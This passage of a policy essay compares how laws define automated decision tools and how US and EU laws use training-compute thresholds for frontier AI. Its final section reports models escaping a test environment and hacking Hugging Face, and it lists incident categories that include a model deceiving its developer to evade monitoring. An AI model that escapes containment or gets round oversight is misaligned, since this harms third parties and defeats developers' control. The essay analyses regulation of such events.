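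Computers play some part in almost every such decision, so legislators need wording that distinguishes software that effectively makes the decision from software that only prints the rejection letter. Most use a human-involvement qualifier, which limits the law to tools that replace a human decision or weigh heavily in one. But an employer or lender controls how its staff use a tool, so it can often remove the tool from the law's coverage by changing an office procedure rather than the software.

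### Why generative AI needed no new wording

The American model for these laws is the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill first introduced in 2019 and never passed. It covered any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" affecting consumers, and mentioned machine learning and statistics only as examples. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions, traces the bill's influence in later bills in Washington state, Connecticut and California.

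The sponsors' 2022 version covers any system, software or process whose computed result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". It excludes "passive computing infrastructure" such as web hosting. Critics often complain that wording like this would cover a spreadsheet. Cavello, who wrote the handbook's entry on the bill, accepts that it would, because a spreadsheet used to make consequential decisions is a consequential technology. Other provisions narrow the bill's coverage to a list of critical decisions and to companies above a minimum size.

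The OECD revised its definition of AI in 2023 partly to cover systems that generate content, such as ChatGPT. The Algorithmic Accountability Act's definition needed no such update. If a landlord pastes rental applications into a chatbot and asks which tenant to choose, the answer is the result of a computation and serves as a basis for a decision, so the chatbot meets the definition whether or not it counts as AI and whatever its maker intended.

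Cavello sees a possible weakness in the word "decision", which the bill does not define. A company whose AI agent closed someone's account might argue that the agent had acted without making a decision.

The Canadian government's definition of an automated decision system is just as broad. It covers any kind of technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers" (quoted in Custis, *OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*). Its list of techniques includes regression, so it clearly covers the kind of credit formula whose status is unclear under the European Commission's guidelines.

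### New York City's three cases

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use an automated employment decision tool for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023), the law covers tools that issue a "simplified output", such as a score, and that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". On an ordinary reading, "substantially assist" would include any score that a recruiter takes seriously.

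The city agency that enforces the law read the phrase more narrowly. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies solely on the tool's output and considers nothing else;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

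The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) noted two weeks later that employers appeared free to use a tool without an audit in any other case. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight, because the score does not count for more than the interview.

The rule depends on the weight an employer assigns to a tool's score, which can differ greatly from the score's influence on the decision. Suppose an employer marks candidates out of ten on three criteria and gives the interview 40% of the total, experience 30% and a tool's score 30%. The employer doesn't need an audit under the rule. But if interviewers give nearly everyone a 7 or an 8 while the tool's scores run from 1 to 10, the interview can separate most candidates by at most 0.4 points and the tool can separate them by up to 2.7, so the tool largely decides the ranking.

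The department defined the technology more broadly, and its final rule widened this part of the definition compared with the draft of December 2022. A computer must still choose at least some of the inputs and their relative importance, so a scorecard whose weights a manager set by hand is outside the law, as it is under the EU's recital 12. The final rule also makes clear that an employer that uses a tool only to sift résumés needs an audit even if people make the final choice, provided the tool's role in the sifting fits one of the three cases.

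According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, employers can "properly note that they are not covered" as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. Bills in the state legislature aimed to close this gap.

### Counting the audits that employers posted

Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's law covers them, and the city keeps no public register of audits. Two months after the law took effect in July 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding audit results from only five companies.

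Wright and colleagues ran a larger search for *Null Compliance* (2024). Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students posed as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. The researchers chose the employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites.

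Researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, they found audit reports from 14 and notices from 12.

The researchers did not call the other 373 employers violators. Some may have used no such tool, or concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the law didn't cover theirs. Others may not have known about the law or may still have been looking for an auditor. An employer could also have done an audit and kept it private, posted it somewhere obscure, or notified candidates by email. Some of these cases are lawful and others are breaches, but a job seeker can't tell them apart. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that visibly complied, but they couldn't calculate a rate of compliance or breach, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

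Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. This is consistent with the qualifier putting most employers outside the law, but it is weak evidence, since few employers replied and "does not apply" can also mean that a firm uses no such tool. One company said that it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, so some employers that disclose nothing are acting lawfully.

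The method probably missed some documents. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send afterwards, and the follow-up emails turned up two audits the search had missed. Employers that recruit at Cornell hire mainly for professional jobs, so the results may not hold for warehouses or shops.

Some employers may also stay silent because their audits found low impact ratios. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If 40% of women and 50% of men advance, the ratio for women is 0.8, the level below which American regulators generally suspect discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that the researchers collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Local Law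 144 does not forbid a low ratio, but a published one could help a plaintiff under other laws. An employer with bad results therefore has a strong reason to decide that its tool is not covered.

A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found more audits, collecting 116 that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. But it found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. The law covers fewer companies than that, because some tracking software stores applications without scoring them, and not all of these companies hire in New York City. The gap is still large enough to make widespread avoidance or breach of the law plausible.

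### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

A regulator with access to company records could tell whether a company was exempt or breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

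All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of firms that had posted audits, so the comparison shows that the city checked poorly among employers that had more or less accepted that the law applied to them. It can't show whether an employer that posted no audit was exempt or in breach. The test calls undermine one argument for the city, because a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance if most complaints are misdirected.

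The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so few or to set up ways of finding violations without them, so nobody will examine the employers that posted nothing unless the department changes its mind. The Comptroller's office found that the law allows proactive enforcement, although *Null Compliance* had said the department lacked proactive powers.

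### California's retreat from "facilitate" to "replace"

In California, a single agency wrote a broad definition and then narrowed it, whereas in New York City the council passed the broad phrase and a city agency narrowed it. California's privacy statute required the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology but did not define the term. The agency's first draft, from late 2023, covered software that uses computation "as whole or part of a system" to make a decision or to "facilitate human decisionmaking", according to Inside Privacy's *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*. This wording was close to that of the federal bill of 2019.

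By November 2024, the software had to "substantially facilitate" a human decision to be covered by the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, meaning that its output had to be "a key factor" in the decision. Businesses objected that even this could cover nearly all ordinary office software, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. One commenter in the agency's file argued that "automated decisionmaking" was a European term of art for decisions "based solely on automated processing".

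The agency rewrote the definition in May 2025 and completed the rules that September. They now cover technology that processes personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". "Substantially replace" sounds like partial replacement, but the agency defines it as making a decision "without human involvement". For a person to count as involved, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), they must:

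- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it, along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

If a manager promotes people mainly on a tool's score but also reads their files, both drafts would have covered the tool. The final rules do not cover it if these conditions hold. As the National Law Review points out, a business can keep using the same technology and avoid the compliance work by involving people sufficiently. Having an untrained clerk click "approve" does not meet the conditions.

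California's test can also give the opposite result from New York's. A score that counts for 90% of a hiring decision falls under Local Law 144 even if a person reviews it carefully, but that review takes it out of the California rules. If nobody looks at the results, a tool whose score has the same weight as an automatic skills test may be covered in California but not in New York.

The California Privacy Protection Agency did not narrow the range of technologies covered in the same way. Calculators, databases and spreadsheets are exempt only if they do not replace human decision-making. The agency also deleted its references to AI, and one commenter feared that companies would claim exemption by calling their algorithms AI. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that fits the definition.

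### "Solely" in European law

The European phrase in that comment comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, national laws and explicit consent, generally with safeguards such as the right to contest the decision. The narrowest qualifier is "solely". Read literally, it would let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign off each result, although European data protection authorities had already said that token human involvement does not count.

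In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read the article broadly in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

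The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22. SCHUFA could say that it had only calculated a number, and the lender could not explain the calculation because it had never seen it.

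The ruling kept the word "solely" but applied it to the calculation of the score, an earlier step in which no person takes part. The comment in California cited the literal European phrase about a year after the Court ruled that a person's later involvement does not always prevent the phrase from applying.

The ruling's implications are less clear for a bank that calculates its own scores, because the case concerned an outside agency. The risk of circumvention is much the same, but since the bank both scores and decides, a court could instead treat the whole process as one decision and examine how much the loan officer actually contributed.

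### Colorado replaces its Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered private companies across much of the economy. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that supporters billed it as the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. The Act never took effect. The legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the Act in federal court. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced the Act.

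The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that x.AI's case could delay it. As of early December 2026, Colorado has no general law on automated decisions in force.

The 2024 Act defined AI systems in wording close to the OECD's and covered those that made a "consequential decision" or were a "substantial factor" in making one. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome", so a score could count even if it did not change the outcome in a particular case.

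The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the requirement that the system be AI. It covers technology that "processes personal data and uses computation" to produce output, such as a score, that people use "to make, guide, or assist a decision". The output must also "materially influence" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and "affects the outcome". This seems harder to prove than a capability to alter the outcome, because a lender could say it would have refused the applicant anyway. But the law lists scoring, ranking and recommending as examples of affecting an outcome, which suggests that an ordinary score will usually qualify. The Attorney General may settle this with rules that include presumptions and examples.

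The new definition covers more kinds of technology than the old one, but is perhaps slightly narrower on how much a tool must influence a decision. The new law cuts companies' duties more than it narrows the definition. Scace notes that the 2024 Act required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, whereas the new law mainly requires notice and transparency. A company must tell people that it uses such a tool. After an adverse decision, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review where this is "commercially reasonable". Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, and the legislature budgeted for 0.4 of a full-time post for the extra work.

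Colorado also uses human review differently from California. In California, having a qualified reviewer exempts the tool from the rules, so the applicant learns nothing about it. In Colorado the tool stays covered, and a rejected applicant can ask for human review. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and must "not default to the system output".

### The lender and the loan officer

Suppose the bank scores loan applicants by logistic regression and advises its staff to refuse anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 8%. A trained loan officer reads each file, sees the score and signs the decision. Officers approve ten of every 1,000 applicants above the 8% threshold. New York's Local Law 144 covers only employment, so for that law the table uses a case where the bank scores job applicants in the same way.

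| Law | Deciding words | Is the score covered? | Change that would take the bank out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 and its rule | "weighted more than any other criterion" | Not for loans; for jobs, yes if it counts most | Give another criterion equal weight |
| California, 2025 rules | "without human involvement" | No, if the officer truly analyses each file | None, beyond keeping the review genuine |
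| GDPR, Article 22 | "solely", as read in SCHUFA | Probably | Have officers reach their own judgment and depart from the score more often |
| Colorado, 2024 Act (never in force) | "substantial factor" | Yes, if the formula counts as AI | Replace the formula with weights set by hand |
| Colorado, 2026 law | "materially influence" | Yes | Stop using the score in the decision |

In New York, the bank could avoid the law by changing a table of weights, and it might still hire the same people. In California, it needs competent officers and, if the agency inquires, evidence that they analyse the files rather than just accept the score. The ten approvals might make an inspector suspicious but would not prove a breach, because the officers might have analysed all 1,000 files and agreed with the score 990 times. California's privacy statute also exempts data already covered by federal financial privacy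 law, which would probably put most consumer loan files outside the rules.

The same ten approvals matter more in Europe, where the SCHUFA judgment depended on how strongly lenders relied on the score in practice. A bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 must change what its officers do, not just what its training manual says. Having a loan officer does not exempt the bank from the EU's high-risk rules, because the Article 6(3) exemption is not available for profiling.

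Colorado's 2026 law is the hardest to avoid because it covers a score that affects lending decisions, regardless of who signs them. It may still have a gap, since it excludes spreadsheets that "require human analysis" and do not use machine learning. A loan officer's hand-weighted scorecard in a spreadsheet would probably be excluded. If the bank put its regression formula into a spreadsheet, the exclusion would depend on whether estimating weights from past loans counts as machine learning.

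## Definition by training compute

Laws on automated decisions apply only once someone uses a tool to make a decision about a person. Legislators wanted duties for the largest general-purpose models to begin earlier, because a model that could help someone build a weapon is dangerous before anyone uses it for that. They needed a feature that a developer could know before release and an official could check later. Since 2023, legislators in the United States and the EU have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model.

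### Why legislators chose compute

The law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes a detailed case for definitions based on training compute. Training a model always requires compute, and developers can estimate the amount before training starts, while auditors can check it afterwards. Training the most advanced models also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities, small companies and individual researchers without a list of exemptions.

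Training compute can stand in for capability because of scaling laws, the measured relationship between the resources used in training and a model's errors. When developers increase compute together with data and model size, the model's errors on text it has not seen before fall fairly smoothly. But fewer errors are only loosely related to any particular ability. For example, GPT-3 models trained with less compute scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

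Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. The article replies that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a self-driving car either crashes or does not. Sudden jumps are a reason to examine every very large model, but they also make the compute count a poor guide to which abilities a model has. The article therefore recommends using a threshold only to select models for further scrutiny, with some way of updating it.

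### What each threshold does

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold. Companies had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

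California's Senate Bill 1047 adopted the 10^26 figure but would have covered a model only if its compute also cost more than $100 million at average cloud rates. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 version, described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

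Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which imposes much lighter duties but uses the same compute threshold, so his objection applies to it too. The legislature knew about this gap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that late amendments to SB 53 had excluded models below the threshold, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may need further legislation.

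Under SB 53, a general model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier model", and its maker is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with revenue above a set threshold must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it close to California's law, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Illinois has since passed a law that also defines frontier models by compute. All three states require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

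One of the EU's two uses of training compute is to identify general-purpose AI models. The AI Act defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however they are sold. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping until they go on the market. This wording gives companies little they can measure, so in July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines with a numerical test. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The consultation draft three months earlier had suggested 10^22 FLOP.

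The Commission calls this test indicative, meaning that training compute alone does not determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it can do only one kind of task.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. California's law has no procedure for rebutting its compute threshold.

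| Law | Threshold in FLOP | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Developer reports to the federal government |
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10^26, if the compute also cost over $100 million | Would have required a safety protocol, a means of shutdown and a risk assessment |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption of systemic risk |
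| EU guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) | 10^23 | Indicates that a model generating language, images or video is general-purpose |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Model is a frontier model, with reports on releases and incidents |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Model is a frontier model, with duties close to California's |

### How to estimate the number

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and of its training data. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually words or parts of words. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. That takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes roughly four more. So:

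training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was about this size. The EU's strictest rules cover a model of this size, but California's law would apply only once its developer had trained it on about 42 trillion tokens.

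Training takes much less compute for a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. If the same model used one parameter in eight, training it on the same data would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold. It would probably be weaker than the dense version, but not in proportion to the reduction in compute. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats each FLOP spent training a model this sparse as worth about three spent on a dense one. At that ratio, a sparse model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could match a dense model trained with 2.7 × 10^26, but California's law would cover only the dense one.

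The other method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. The Commission's guidelines accept either method if the provider believes the result is within 30% of the true figure. An official who knows how many chips a company rented, and for how long, can use the hardware method to check the company's figure without seeing the model. Disagreements are more likely to be about which computations to include.

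### What the count includes

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of general text. The laws count more than that but differ in what they include.

SB 53's definition, as quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, also counts the compute for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The law journal article described these later stages as needing far less compute than pre-training, but developers have since used much more reinforcement learning to train models that reason through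 problems at length. A model could therefore be above 10^26 under California's definition but below it in the usual published estimate.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. The EU's recitals include the compute used to generate it. If a model with a trillion active parameters generates five trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that takes 10^25 FLOP, and any training would then put the new model over the EU's threshold. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. An official could argue that generating the data is part of "the original training run", but a developer could reply that the legislature listed the compute to be added to that run and didn't include synthetic data.

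Training compute is harder to count for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the answers of a large one and acquires much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. The EU's wording includes the compute used to generate those answers, but neither the EU's list nor California's mentions the far larger amount used to train the large model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million.

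None of the laws counts compute spent when people use a model, even though a model can do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Over a model's life, its users may consume several orders of magnitude more compute than its training did, according to the law journal article. Leaving this compute out makes sense, because otherwise a model's legal status could depend on its customers, and the developer could not know that status before release. But it also means the law treats two products built on the same model alike, even if they differ greatly in what they can do.

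### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out the original training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Its duties as provider cover only the modification, so it does not have to document the original developer's work.

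California's rule depends on the person as well as the model. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on a frontier model to meet the threshold. Suppose a startup downloads the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 8 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.16 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But the startup and the original developer each used less than 10^26, so on the plainest reading neither is a frontier developer or has any duties. In the EU, the startup would become the provider because it used well over a third of the original compute.

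The EU's rule has a different weakness, since a modification that uses little compute can still be dangerous. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals to help with weapons takes far less than a third of the compute used in the original training. SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for such modifications. Under the June 2024 version, a model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become a new covered model with a new developer, while anything less would have counted as a derivative of the original. The original developer would have had to put reasonable safeguards in place against critical harm from both the model and its derivatives. Developers of downloadable models had reason to dislike that rule, because they have little control over a model once other people have downloaded it.

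### Hooker's critique and the filter defence

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in July 2024. She questioned whether a count of operations is a meaningful measure of risk and concluded that the thresholds as written were likely to fail.

Hooker's main objection to compute thresholds was that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Small recent models were already outperforming much larger ones from a year or two before. Better data, instruction fine-tuning, and letting a model use tools or reason step by step can all improve it greatly while adding little or nothing to its training compute. She also thought that researchers were bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody could justify one threshold over another. The right threshold would also differ between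 fields, because protein models need far less compute than language models. She did not want governments to ignore compute altogether. If they kept thresholds, she wanted them to change with the technology and be one part of a wider index of risk.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* concedes most of these facts. It cites research finding that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. It argues that a threshold does not have to measure risk accurately if it is used only to select models for closer examination. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer runs some tests and has no further obligations.

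Using a compute threshold as a first filter works for harmless models above the line, which a closer look can clear, but not for dangerous models below it, which don't get that closer look. Medical screening has the same problem, because doctors can correct a false alarm with a second test but don't give that test to patients whom the first one cleared. The threshold should therefore be low enough to include some models that turn out to be harmless. The EU's threshold of 10^25, with its rebuttal procedure, fits this approach better than the American threshold of 10^26.

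### The thresholds in 2026

In October 2025, a month after Newsom signed SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the law's training-compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did not, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or trick into breaking their rules than similar American models.

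In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic is one of the companies that SB 53 was written for, so if most of its models fall below the law's threshold, the threshold excludes much of what it was meant to cover. Anthropic had already said in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though it then expected its future models to be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

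McCandlish's statement does not settle Anthropic's position under SB 53. The word "most" allows for some models above the compute threshold, and a single such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a report on release applies only to frontier models, so Anthropic could release a model below the threshold without a report. Anthropic's position also depends on whether McCandlish counted the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, as the statute does.

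David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gives a much higher figure for the leading models, about 10^27 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his remarks of 30 November 2026, made after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal safety legislation. Sacks argued that a threshold a hundred times lower would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while richer companies could absorb the cost.

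Outside estimates support the figure of 10^27 for the largest models. The LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* starts from about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Running for three months at 40% of capacity, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The page gives about 10^27 as a reasonable estimate for Mythos, Anthropic's largest model, and for an OpenAI model known as Spud. These figures are guesses based on hardware, but they are compatible with what McCandlish said. A company can train one very large model and several smaller ones in the same year, and the smaller ones can learn from the largest.

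The same figures give a rough test of Sacks's complaint about cost. At 40% of capacity, one such chip performs 8 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, or about $7 million at an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour. An independent programmer will not spend that, but a startup with investors might, so Sacks is partly right. But his worry is about firms rather than models, and a legislature could address it with a revenue test and keep the lower threshold. At the same prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million. SB 1047 would have excluded it because the bill also required the compute to cost more than $100 million.

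Progress in algorithms makes the problem worse over time. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which otherwise praises SB 53, objects that a fixed 10^26 line drifts as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, it doubles a little over four times in the 38 months between Biden's order in October 2023 and December 2026. At that rate, a level of performance that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 5 × 10^24 at the end, which is below even the EU's threshold.

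Meanwhile, developers keep spending more, so the number of models above any fixed threshold grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, concluded that regulators would have to handle many covered models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would limit the number of covered models but miss more of the efficient models that McCandlish described.

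Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would cover about 15 new models a year, which a regulator could manage. But the largest runs are now near 10^27, so the threshold would be about 10^26, and most of the year's Claude models would still be below it.

On this evidence Hooker was right about the 10^26 line. Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly say that legislators did not follow their advice to include a way to update the threshold, and the American figure has stayed at 10^26 since 2023. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change it, but only the legislature can make the change. Compute still separates a handful of companies from nearly everyone else, since only a rich company can afford 10^27 FLOP, but it has become a poor way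 to tell which of those companies' models need attention.

### The Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident triggered no disclosure rule in California and that the public learned of it from OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days.

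SB 53 could have failed to apply for any of three reasons: the models' compute was too low, the models had not been released, or the event was not the kind that companies must report under the law. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. This explanation points to the third reason, which does not depend on how much compute the models used.

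There was no transparency report because a developer must publish one only when it releases a model, and these models were unreleased. But SB 53 does cover some unreleased models. According to the California Department of Technology's page on the law, companies must file summaries of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use of frontier models". The duty to report critical safety incidents also has no exception for models that are still inside the company. Those reports are due within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

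So the definition of a "critical safety incident" decides the matter. The Act recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

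No one has reported injuries from the break-in at Hugging Face, which rules out the first and third kinds. The second depends on the meaning of catastrophic risk. The Act includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if they risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, figures that the National Law Review also gives. The fourth kind is the closest, because it requires no injury and the models did get past their developer's controls. But escaping a test environment is not necessarily deceiving the developer, and the state would also have had to find that the escape made a catastrophe on that scale materially more likely, which it evidently did not.

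Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. The bill's text supports him on this point. Under the June 2024 version, a developer would have had to report within 72 hours any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents included a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. A model that escapes its test environment and attacks another company fits that wording fairly well, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage had risen. The law would have applied only if the models had passed both the compute test and the $100 million cost test.

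OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation. It also proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The second proposal would have covered the July incident, because it describes what the model does and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The first proposal alone would not have covered it, because it left the definition of an incident unchanged.

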